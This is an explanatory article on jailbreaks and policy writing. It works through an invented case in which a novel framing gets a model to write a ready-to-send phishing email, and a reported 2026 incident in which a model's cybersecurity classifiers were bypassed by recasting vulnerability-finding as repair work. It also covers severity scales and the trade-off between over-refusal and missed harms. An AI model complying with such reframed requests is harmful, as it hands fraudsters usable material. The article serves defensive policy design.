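# Writing a policy against a harm exposed by a jailbreak, and enforcing it in code

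## What a jailbreak, a policy and its enforcement are

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model to produce something its safeguards should have prevented. The word comes from smartphones, where it meant removing the manufacturer's restrictions. An attacker can jailbreak a chat model by typing text into the same box as everyone else, without tampering with the software. Some jailbreaks yield a single bad answer, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests of a given class.

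Whoever runs the model can respond with a policy, a written rule that states which exchanges it covers and what the model or the system around it must do about them. An exchange is a user's prompt and the model's answer, taken together. Enforcement is whatever makes the policy take effect, and each measure that contributes to it, in the model or around it, is a safeguard. No safeguard is complete, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, conceded in its account of its own jailbreak filters that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

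### How a chat model learns to refuse

A chat model begins as a neural network that developers train on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. At that stage the network will continue any text, whether it is a chemistry lesson or a fraudulent letter. Developers then train it further on conversations, in which it writes only the assistant's part. To train it to refuse harmful requests, they supply examples in which a user asks for something dangerous and the assistant declines, or they have the model produce several answers and reward the acceptable ones. Each round of training shifts the network's numerical weights slightly and makes refusals more probable after requests that resemble those in training.

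Many requests could serve either a harmful or a harmless purpose. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (August 2025) opens with a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from someone planning a holiday show or someone building explosives. OpenAI calls such prompts dual-use. Since GPT-5, it has trained its models to respond with safe completions, which help as much as possible while leaving out dangerous detail.

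An operator can also give the model rules at the time of use, through a system prompt. This text comes before the conversation, usually hidden from the user, and sets the assistant's task, its tone and the subjects it should avoid. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, divides this layer into "system" messages from OpenAI and "developer" messages from the firms that build products on its models. The application assigns these roles, so a user of a finished product cannot give a message a higher-ranking role by claiming that role in the text. But the model's training determines how much weight it gives each role. The system prompt and the user's message reach the network as one sequence of tokens, and no separate mechanism stops the network from writing what the system prompt forbids.

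Refusal is therefore learned behaviour, and no fixed condition turns it off. A trained model refuses with some probability, which depends on all the text in its context, and a jailbreak is a text that lowers that probability enough for the model to comply.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's released models fall short of its written rules. Training can lag behind revisions to the rules or accidentally teach something that contradicts them. Two other reasons bear more directly on jailbreaks. Training cannot cover every situation that arises in use, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently when the situation changes. For example, a model trained to refuse thousands of blunt requests for scam emails may have learned to react to the bluntness rather than the scam.

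A model that breaks a rule can often state it correctly and explain the reason for it when asked. Stating a rule and following it are separate behaviours, and training may have reliably produced only one of them. Anthropic found that when Claude processes a dubious request, its internal activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to each token) contain patterns that roughly mean "this seems harmful" before the model has formulated any response. Attackers can manipulate the final output much more easily than these patterns, according to the company, so a network can represent a request as harmful and still comply with it.

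Training alone stopped few jailbreaks in Anthropic's own tests. Attempts against a Claude model without outside filters succeeded 86% of the time, and the company's first generation of filters reduced that rate to 4.4%. Both rates are for deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

### An invented case: the phishing email

In an invented example, a user tells a chat model that they are writing a novel about a gang of fraudsters. They ask for a scene in which one character writes an email to the customers of a real bank, which they name, and they want the email included in full. The model would have declined a plain request for a phishing email, a message that poses as a trusted sender to get passwords or money from the reader. This time it writes a few paragraphs of story and then the complete email, in the bank's name. The email doesn't depend on the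 story, so anyone could copy it and send it unchanged.

The user may really be a novelist, but the model can't verify this. As OpenAI points out, an assistant has only the current interaction to go on, which rarely shows the user's intent or how the output will be used.

Several perfectly legitimate requests lie close to this one:

- A security officer wants material that trains staff to recognise phishing.
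- A bank customer pastes in a suspicious message and asks whether it is genuine.
- A novelist wants the same scene without a usable email, told perhaps through the fraudster's nerves or the victim's bad morning.

These requests share most of their vocabulary with the jailbreak. The customer's request may even contain a complete phishing email, but the email is in the prompt, and the answer is a warning.

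### Three documents called "policy"

After an incident like this, someone will propose changing the policy. "Policy" can mean a document for users, for the model or for a filter, and changing one doesn't change the others.

A usage policy sets rules for people. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, from individuals to businesses that build on its models. Anthropic announced the current revision on 8 October 2026, effective 12 November, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026). Users may not generate content for phishing. They also may not impersonate real organisations to mislead an audience about a text's source, although clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction are exempt. Jailbreaking without Anthropic's prior authorisation is itself a violation.

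Whether a user violates most of these clauses depends on what they do with the output. A novelist who prints the email in a book that readers know to be fiction has probably violated neither the phishing clause nor the impersonation clause, but a fraudster who sends the same email has violated both. The penalties also apply to the user. Anthropic may issue a warning, restrict access, or suspend or close the account. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, anyone who breaks or circumvents the rules may also lose access. Such penalties may deter people, but they do not remove the email that the user already has.

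Behaviour rules are addressed to the model. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, use the term "model spec" for a document that describes how a developer intends its models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* is one of these, and its core is a ranking of instructions, the chain of command:

1. Root rules come only from the Spec and its detailed policies, and no message can override them.
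2. System rules come from OpenAI and may vary with the product or the user's age.
3. Developer instructions come from the firm that built the application.
4. User instructions come from the person typing.
5. Guidelines are weak defaults, which context alone can override. A request to talk like a pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

Quoted text and tool outputs have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. OpenAI also instructs the model not to let lower-ranking text influence how it interprets higher-ranking principles. In the case of the phishing email, "it's for a novel" is a statement from a user, so it cannot override a root rule against helping to break the law. If the model had followed the ranking, it would have written the scene and left out the usable email.

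This ranking comes from the October 2025 version of the Spec, which OpenAI has since revised, including on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the text around five values, including harm minimisation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for Claude, which the company uses in training. Anthropic admits in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that the model's outputs might not always live up to the document, and OpenAI admits the same about its Spec. Better behaviour rules help only to the extent that training teaches the model to follow them, and a jailbreak is a case where training did not do so.

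A filter's instructions are for software that examines exchanges and flags or blocks some of them. Anthropic writes these instructions as a classifier constitution, which is a separate document from Claude's constitution. It lists allowed and forbidden content in ordinary language. Anthropic uses it to generate training examples for its classifiers, the learned models that score how likely a text is to break a policy. In Anthropic's example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

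Other filters take the written policy as input each time they run. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how to write policies for one such filter, a guard model, which is a language model used as a classifier. The guide's sample policy on spam puts phishing in its most severe category, where the filter must mark the text as invalid and escalate the case. The filter gives each item two labels, one for whether the content contains spam and one for whether the user is asking for spam. These labels could easily differ in the invented exchange, since the user asked for a chapter of a novel and the answer contains a phishing email. A filter that recorded only the request could miss the email.

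A sentence that works in one of these documents can fail in another. "Do not generate content for phishing" is clear enough to a person, who knows whether they mean to send the email. A filter can't detect that intention, so its instructions have to describe features of the text.

### Four points where code can act

Software outside the model can intervene at four points along the path of an exchange.

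Code can check the prompt before the model receives it. Blocking it then saves the compute of generating a response, and the user sees none of the harmful text. But the code has only the prompt to judge by. In the phishing case, the prompt asks for a scene in a novel, and such requests usually deserve an answer. The message the bank customer pasted would look far more alarming.

Code can also check the answer while the model generates it. A chat model writes token by token, and many products display the text as it arrives. Code can test the growing answer at intervals and stop it. The opening paragraphs of the scene would pass, and the check would have to react once the email began to appear, when the user might already have some of it. Code can also run a small classifier, called a probe, on the network's internal activations. Anthropic's newer system screens all traffic with a probe. The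 model computes the activations anyway, so reading them adds very little computation.

If the product holds the answer back until it is complete, code can check the whole text together with the prompt that led to it. The user waits longer, but the check can use the most important evidence in the phishing case, a finished email in a real bank's name. The prompt also helps with disguised answers. In one of Anthropic's examples, attackers got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". Such an answer looks innocent without the prompt that set up the code word.

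Some models can act as well as write, and their output may be a command to a mail program to send an email. OpenAI lists sending an email among the actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, so any check on the command has to run before the program carries it out.

**On the logs afterwards.** Code can check stored exchanges after the user has received the answers. This is too late to withhold the email, but no user is waiting, so the check can use slower, more accurate models and compare many conversations. Only such a comparison is likely to expose one person who spreads requests over several accounts, which Anthropic forbids. The results can go to human reviewers and lead to warnings, suspensions or a better rule. Anthropic keeps this kind of judgement separate from its real-time blocks, and states that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

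### False positives and false negatives

A check produces a false positive when it flags or blocks a harmless exchange, and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. Turning away the bank customer who wanted to know whether a message was genuine would be a false positive. The phishing email inside the chapter was a false negative. A crude check that searched prompts for a bank's name next to the word "password" could make both errors, since the customer's pasted message would match and the novelist's request might not. Even without a filter, the model can refuse harmless requests, which is usually called over-refusal.

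Even a low refusal rate can affect many harmless queries on a large service. Anthropic reports that its first classifiers raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 additional refusals per million, and that its newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or 500 per million, during a month on live traffic.

Both terms presuppose a policy. Suppose the security officer asks for a realistic training email in the name of a real bank. Whether a block would be a mistake depends on whether the policy allows such emails, and nobody can count the errors until someone has decided that. Even then, wrong refusals are easier to count than wrongly allowed requests, because the people refused tend to notice and some of them complain. A fraudster who gets the email has no reason to report it, so the operator will learn of it, if at all, from its own testers, a search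 of the logs or the bank.

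## Working out what harm the jailbreak exposed

Suppose the bank complains, and the operator finds the phishing email in its logs. A rule against fiction about fraud would target the novel, the most conspicuous part of the exchange, but it would also turn away anyone writing a crime story with a con artist in it. That includes the novelist who wants a scene about the victim's bad morning, without a usable email. The rule also wouldn't stop another user from getting the same email under a different pretext.

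When a jailbreak uses a fictional story to get a model to write a harmful email, the harm is the email, and the story is the technique used to get it. A rule against the harm describes the output and what someone could do with it, so it applies to the email whatever story came before.

Sorting jailbreaks by technique is still useful for testing. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, has developed a taxonomy that assigns each single-turn attack to exactly one category, based on how it manipulates the model. Testers can use it to see which kinds of attack a safeguard withstands. But an operator can't tell from the category what to forbid, because someone can use the same technique to request a phishing email or a harmless limerick.

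### From the exchange to a statement of harm

The operator starts by saving the exchange verbatim, including the system prompt, every earlier message and the answer, along with the model's version and settings. Because refusals vary from run to run, the operator should also rerun the conversation a number of times and record how often the model produces the email. A jailbreak that works once in fifty attempts is a different problem from one that works every time, and the operator will need this rate later to tell whether a fix helped.

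The next step is to vary the framing and the request separately. If both change at once, either could explain a refusal. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark holds the request constant. Testers send the model a plain harmful request, called the seed prompt, and record the response. An attack generator then wraps the same request in role-play, indirection, translation or a multi-turn conversation. According to MLCommons, an evaluator model receives each answer together with the seed prompt, which helps it label the answer correctly despite the framing. MLCommons calls the difference between the plain and attacked results the Resilience Gap, and reports it for each type of hazard and overall.

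An operator can do this by hand on a small scale, and should then do the reverse: keep the novel and change what the user asks for. In the invented case, the results might look like this:

| Request | Asked plainly | Asked as part of the novel |
|---|---|---|
| Complete email in the real bank's name | Refuses | Writes it |
| Complete email in an invented bank's name | Refuses | Writes it |
| Scene about the fraud, without the email | Writes it | Writes it |
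| Instructions for forging a passport | Refuses | Refuses |

The model writes the scene without the email either way, and nobody could defraud a customer with that scene, so fiction about fraud is not the harm. The novel doesn't get the model to explain passport forgery, so the technique has limits. A fraudster can replace the invented bank's name with a real one in seconds, so the operator's rule shouldn't define the harm only by the use of a real bank's name.

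The operator then checks whether people could already get the same material from a weaker model or a web search. For phishing emails they largely can, since banks publish examples to warn their customers, so the model hasn't supplied rare expertise. It still saves a fraudster some effort, because it can write fresh, fluent emails in many languages and in as many versions as the fraudster wants.

Finally, the operator states the harm in one sentence, for example: "The model wrote a ready-to-send email that claims to be from a bank and asks for the reader's password, which a fraudster could use to get into customers' accounts." Someone who has never heard of the novel could use this sentence to recognise the next case. "The user fooled the model with a story" would not help them, because it describes the technique. "The model helped with fraud" is too vague, and would also cover an explanation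 of how phishing works, which the bank's customers may need.

The details in the sentence can also determine which filter should act. Anthropic lists phishing that delivers malware among the uses that the cybersecurity classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model should always block. Scams that involve no malware are outside those classifiers' scope, although separate classifiers block some out-of-scope activities. An email with an infected attachment and an email that asks for a password could therefore come under different rules, even if the same jailbreak produced both.

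### How a jailbreak took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, Fable 5 went offline for almost three weeks because of a dispute over what harm a jailbreak had exposed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had released it on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners for defensive work, with fewer safeguards. It released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

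Researchers at Amazon found that Fable 5 refused to look for security flaws in some code but complied when they presented the job as ordinary repair work. It identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, reported that the Trump administration heard about the finding through channels that included a phone call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the White House.

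On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both models, which barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, writes in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that no government had used these powers to restrict an AI model before. It adds that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic neither fixed the flaw immediately nor took the model offline.

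Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only verbal evidence, while the administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials had reportedly concluded that if researchers in the US could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. That may well be true of the technique, but it doesn't establish what an adversary would gain by using it.

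Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models to test whether the technique had exposed a capability unique to Mythos. Many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any such capability.

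The company had an obvious interest in that result, and few outsiders could check it because few had seen Amazon's report. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that other models could review code similarly. Their daily work with such models gave them a basis for these claims, but most were judging the report from descriptions of it.

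### The argument over defensive work

One outsider, Katie Moussouris, had read the report, which Anthropic shared with her. She runs the security firm Luta Security and has advised the US government on export controls. She said Anthropic was not paying her (Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris argues that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, not because the researchers had bypassed a guardrail. Defenders need a model that can fix the bugs in a file, explain why the fix matters and write tests to confirm that it works, which she calls the most valuable thing AI can do for defensive security. She also argues that removing this capability would make the model worse at repairing software, and that controls on American models wouldn't reach the foreign and open-weight models she expected to catch up within months.

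Moussouris had seen a similar mistake. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. She was among the experts who spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work.

Attackers can make defensive requests too, which is a problem for her argument. As Kahn points out, Fable 5 had to find the vulnerabilities in order to fix them, so an attacker could use the same process to find flaws in someone else's code. Moussouris says the researchers took several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts that test whether a patch works, while Anthropic describes code that demonstrates an exploit. These may be the same thing, since one way to test a patch is to try the attack it should prevent.

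Anthropic agreed with much of what Moussouris said about the harm. It described the behaviour as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" and a borderline case for its safeguards. But it did not agree that the model should therefore have been allowed to do the work. Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and the Amazon technique bypassed the block on requests within that margin. On this account, the safeguard failed but very little harm was exposed.

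Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government to train a new classifier against the behaviour in the report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic published no equivalent figure for the same work requested under other framings. The company also acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more.

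The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. Anthropic blocked the reported technique almost completely, but doing so weakened the model for defence, roughly as she had warned.

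The harm that the new classifier prevents is less clear. The system passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities, so a user might get much the same help from the weaker model. The classifier helped to end a political crisis, and it may stop attackers from using the technique as a first step towards something worse. But if Anthropic's tests were right, the output in Amazon's report was not a strong reason for a new restriction.

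### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how much harmful behaviour they unlock:

- A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers, but usually only to something that they block as a precaution and that is very unlikely to do harm.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour and little else. Anthropic typically considers these low to moderate in severity, because the narrowness limits the attacker.
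- A universal jailbreak is the kind that concerns Anthropic most, because a single technique opens up a whole class of harm.

Based on the table above, the novel is a narrow harmful jailbreak, because it produces phishing emails but no help with passports. It would be universal if the same framing had also produced help with forgery, malware and most other crimes. It would be minor if the policy blocked all imitation bank emails as a precaution and the novel had produced only a harmless one, such as an email marked "training example" across the top that didn't ask for a password.

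CNAS describes an early universal jailbreak called "Do Anything Now", a block of text that users could add to almost any question to make the first version of ChatGPT answer it. Developers have since made universal jailbreaks much harder to find, but not impossible. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found one for GPT-5.5 within six hours of red-teaming (deliberately trying to defeat the safeguards).

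On 30 June Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and that it considered all the reported jailbreaks minor. But according to CNAS, the same institute had jailbroken Fable 5 in single-turn conversations within hours, and within days had extended the technique to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. CNAS takes this from Anthropic's documentation for the model but doesn't say what the technique unlocked, so its account isn't enough to grade the jailbreak's severity.

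The number of jailbreaks that work on a model doesn't show how severe they are, since eleven minor ones could matter less than a single universal one. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that when the AI security firm 0DIN tested Fable 5 on its first day, 11 previously known jailbreaks worked. The same firm counted 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. The decline suggests that Anthropic's safeguards had improved considerably, although the suspension cut the Fable 5 tests short, so the true number may be higher.

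### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

At the time of the dispute, AI companies and governments had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. In early July Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It applies to cybersecurity and has four axes:

| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
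|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

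Capability gain is about skill in hacking and ease of weaponization is about skill in using language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the output. If a model lists a hundred supposed vulnerabilities and only an expert can pick out the real ones, the capability gain is lower because the attacker still needs expert judgement.

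The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Without this rule, a well-known jailbreak that works on the first try could get a high total even if it gave attackers no new capability.

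Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think the axes understate the danger, but they may not lower it. They might raise it when a narrow, unreliable technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, when no repair is possible soon, or when the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with others.

Anthropic illustrates the capability axis with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability, made public in December 2021, in a logging program used across the internet. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. A jailbroken model that finds the same flaw today provides no capability gain, because every scanner already detects it. Since the tools available to attackers change, a severity score should be dated, and an operator who wrote a rule because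 of a high score should check later whether the reason still holds.

On this scale, the Amazon finding would probably have been CJS-0, because all eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. That rating depends on accepting Anthropic's tests, which is a weakness of any scale that companies apply to their own models. The floor stops a company from arguing a score down once it has been calculated, but the company can still dispute the capability gain, and a zero there decides the overall score. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Gleave, the head of the testing organisation FAR.AI, and others, describes the same problem from the position of outside researchers. It says that laboratories listen to these researchers but contest the severity of their findings and decide alone when to update safeguards.

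The scale was modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay in a security newsletter, supports a common scale but warns against repeating the mistakes made with CVSS. For years, organisations used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. The CJS scale has a similar gap. It would give a jailbreak the same score on a customer-service chatbot as on a model with access to a company's live systems, although the consequences could be very different.

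CNAS proposes its own scale, which covers part of this gap. Three of its axes roughly match Anthropic's: how many requests the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain the technique. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works only for a single answer or also through a long conversation or an extended task that the model carries out by itself. CNAS wants government bodies to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models, which would make the result less dependent on the developer. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since taken up the discussion and by 10 November had proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

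### When no new rule is needed

Sometimes the diagnosis shows that the output was harmless. The operator's rule may then be too broad, and users may have bypassed it to do legitimate work. Moussouris saw the Amazon case this way. Anthropic's safety margin can justify refusing some harmless requests, but each extension of the margin needs its own justification, and the existence of a jailbreak is not one.

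Other jailbreaks expose something the operator never needed to protect. For instance, some techniques make Claude reveal its system prompt, but Anthropic publishes those prompts itself and doesn't try to prevent their disclosure as a cybersecurity risk.

A new rule is also unnecessary if an existing one covers the output. If the model's behaviour rules and the filter's instructions both forbid ready-to-send phishing emails, a third prohibition will add nothing. The operator should find out why the model and the filter failed to apply the rules they had. The problem is especially likely to be a failure to apply existing rules when the jailbreak is universal, meaning that it defeats the safeguards for many harms at once. Writing a separate rule for each harm would not fix the weakness those safeguards share.

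Comparing the model with weaker ones works well for cybersecurity, where a lack of expertise holds many attackers back and a model that supplies none makes little difference. The comparison is less reliable for harms that don't depend on expertise. A threatening letter to a named person frightens that person even if many other models would have written it. The comparison can also become circular, because every operator could excuse its own model by pointing to everyone else's.

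Phishing is in between. Fraudsters could already get such emails elsewhere, so the jailbreak hasn't given them a new ability, but fluent emails in any quantity make the fraud cheaper. A finished email in a bank's name also has few legitimate uses that a clearly marked example wouldn't serve as well. So although a zero-gain rule would let the operator do nothing, the operator has good reason to add a rule against these emails if the filter's instructions don't yet cover them.

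## How broad the rule should be

An operator that decides to add a rule against phishing emails still has to choose how much the rule should cover. A blanket rule bans a whole topic, whatever the user wants with it. A narrow rule bans one kind of output and leaves the rest of the topic open. For the invented case, the options might run like this, from broadest to narrowest:

| The model must not | Harmless requests the rule blocks | Harmful requests it misses |
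|---|---|---|
| Discuss fraud | Crime novels with a con artist, questions about consumer law, the bank customer's question | Very few |
| Discuss phishing | The bank customer's question, the security officer's training course | Other scams, such as fake investment offers |
| Write any message in a bank's name | Clearly marked training examples, a bank employee's draft of a genuine notice | Phishing in the name of a courier or a tax office |
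| Write a ready-to-send message that poses as a trusted sender and asks for passwords or money | A realistic email for an authorised test of a firm's own staff | An email that the user requests in harmless-looking parts |
| Write a message that names this particular bank and asks for a password | Almost none | The same email with another bank's name |

An operator in a hurry might well write the last of these rules because it fits the incident exactly, but it would be nearly useless by the next day. The ban on discussing fraud would stay useful for much longer, though most of the people it turned away would not be fraudsters.

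### Rules that cover too much or too little

Lawmakers face the same choice, and legal theorists have terms for it. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) describes a rule as a generalisation and calls the reason behind it the rule's background justification. One of his examples is a minimum driving age of sixteen. The justification is that only responsible drivers should drive, and age is a rough guide to responsibility. Some fifteen-year-olds would drive carefully, so the rule is over-inclusive, meaning that it covers cases its justification doesn't. It is also under-inclusive, because it allows many reckless adults to drive. The ban on messages in a bank's name has both faults, since it stops the employee's genuine notice and permits the fake courier notice.

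When following a rule wouldn't serve its purpose, the person applying it can either decide the case by that purpose or follow the rule anyway. People who do the first are treating the rule as only a rule of thumb. Schauer thinks a rule in the full sense exists only when people do the second. In his example, a restaurant has a sign that says "No dogs allowed". A waiter who admits a well-behaved guide dog has narrowed the rule to suit its purpose, and a waiter who turns away a bear has broadened it.

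In many jailbreaks, the user argues that the justification for a ban doesn't apply to their request, for example by saying that a phishing email is "for a novel." A model that decides each case on its merits has to assess that claim, which it can't verify. If the rule applies whatever reason the user gives, the user gains nothing by inventing a better one.

Schauer's defence of binding rules rests on how often the people applying them make mistakes. Case-by-case judgement would give better results if these people could always recognise a genuine exception, but they can't. He argues that a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand decisions is better than one that makes ten, even if some of the six look silly and a sensible person could have avoided them. It can therefore be rational to design a system that forbids exceptions even when the decision-maker sincerely believes they are justified.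 For Schauer, whether this favours rules depends on who is deciding, the setting, the number of mistakes, and the harm that each kind of mistake does.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) separates the choice of when a law gets its content from the choice of how detailed it is, which are easy to confuse. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before anyone acts, while a court settles the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive safely, afterwards. A rule can be simple or complex, and a complex one with many exceptions may fit its purpose closely.

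"Do not discuss phishing" is a simple rule, while "Do not write anything that would help a fraudster more than the public" is a standard, which the model or filter has to interpret every time. An operator who finds the simple rule too blunt can replace it with a standard or with a more detailed rule that exempts the bank customer and the security officer. Somebody has to work out those exemptions in advance, which is easier to justify for a filter that will apply them to a million exchanges a day than for a rule that applies twice a year.

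### The case for each end

A blanket rule is easy to apply because the model or filter only has to recognise the topic, not decide whether an email is ready to send or who is likely to use it. Users can predict what the rule forbids, and an operator can write it within hours of an incident. It also covers variations nobody has thought of yet.

The greatest advantage of a blanket rule against jailbreaks is that most pretexts leave the topic unchanged. A request for a phishing email is about phishing whether it comes from a novelist, a teacher or a police officer. The rule still has gaps, because an attacker can try to hide the topic, for example with code words like the "food flavorings" in Anthropic's example. But hiding the topic from the filter while keeping it clear to the model is harder than making up a reason for the request.

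A blanket rule often blocks the people it was meant to protect. A bank customer who can't find out whether a message is genuine may type a password into a fraudster's website, and the rule will then have helped cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Security staff need to see attacks to defend against them, and Moussouris made much the same complaint about the restrictions on Fable 5.

A narrow rule spares these users, but applying it takes judgement. Two careful people could disagree about whether an email with a blank where the bank's name should go is "ready to send", and an attacker can argue over every such distinction. Attackers who find out where the rule stops can also ask for something just outside it and do the remaining work themselves. The operator can extend the rule to cover each gap, but only after someone has used it.

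Partial answers and verified access for professionals can make it easier to choose how broad the rule should be, because wrongful blocks then do less harm. The operator must still decide which requests get the restricted treatment.

### The trade-off in numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, and in 100 of them the user is after a usable phishing email. The operator tests a blanket rule and a narrow rule on the same traffic:

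| | Blanket rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges blocked | 2,000 | 150 |
| Harmful exchanges blocked | 99 | 80 |
| Harmless exchanges blocked | 1,901 | 70 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 1 | 20 |

The blanket rule blocks 99% of the harmful exchanges and only about 0.19% of the harmless ones. But harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one, so 95% of the exchanges it blocks are harmless. For the narrow rule, the share is slightly under half.

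The blanket rule stops 19 more harmful exchanges than the other rule but also makes 1,831 more wrongful blocks, or about 96 for each additional harmful exchange stopped. It is therefore the better choice only if missing one harmful exchange is worse than about 96 wrongful blocks.

The same reasoning works for any pair of rules. Let p be the base rate, which is the share of all exchanges that are harmful. Let d be a rule's detection rate, the share of harmful exchanges that it blocks, and f its false positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges that it blocks. If a miss costs M and a wrongful block costs B, the average cost per exchange is

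p × (1 − d) × M + (1 − p) × f × B

The left-hand term is the cost of misses and the right-hand term is the cost of wrongful blocks. Setting the blanket rule's cost below the narrow rule's and rearranging gives the condition for choosing the blanket rule:

M / B > [(1 − p) / p] × [(f of blanket − f of narrow) / (d of blanket − d of narrow)]

In the example, (1 − p) / p is 9,999, the false positive rates differ by about 0.00183, and the detection rates differ by 0.19. The result is again about 96, from 9,999 × 0.00183 / 0.19.

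The base rate has a large effect. If both rules keep the same detection and false positive rates while the number of fraudsters changes, the break-even point moves almost in proportion:

| Harmful exchanges per million | Blanket rule is better if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 964 wrongful blocks |
| 100 | about 96 wrongful blocks |
| 1,000 | about 10 wrongful blocks |

A blanket rule can therefore make sense for a bulk email tool that attracts fraudsters but be wasteful for a general chatbot that has few of them. The share of fraudsters among users may also rise for a while after a jailbreak becomes public, which could justify a temporary broad rule.

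The choice also depends on how severe a miss is. If the operator judges a miss to be as bad as 50 wrongful blocks (M = 50), the blanket rule does harm equal to 1,951 wrongful blocks a day and the narrow rule 1,070, so the narrow rule is better. If M is 200, the totals are 2,101 and 4,070, and the blanket rule is better. For help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the blanket rule would be better at almost any plausible value of M, even with a very low base rate.

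Having no rule is also an option, and a comparison can mislead if it leaves that option out or includes no other alternative. With each miss counted as 50 units, letting all 100 harmful exchanges through would total 5,000 units, and the blanket rule looks much better than that. An operator who compared it only with having no rule would adopt it without noticing that the narrow rule's total was little more than half the blanket rule's.

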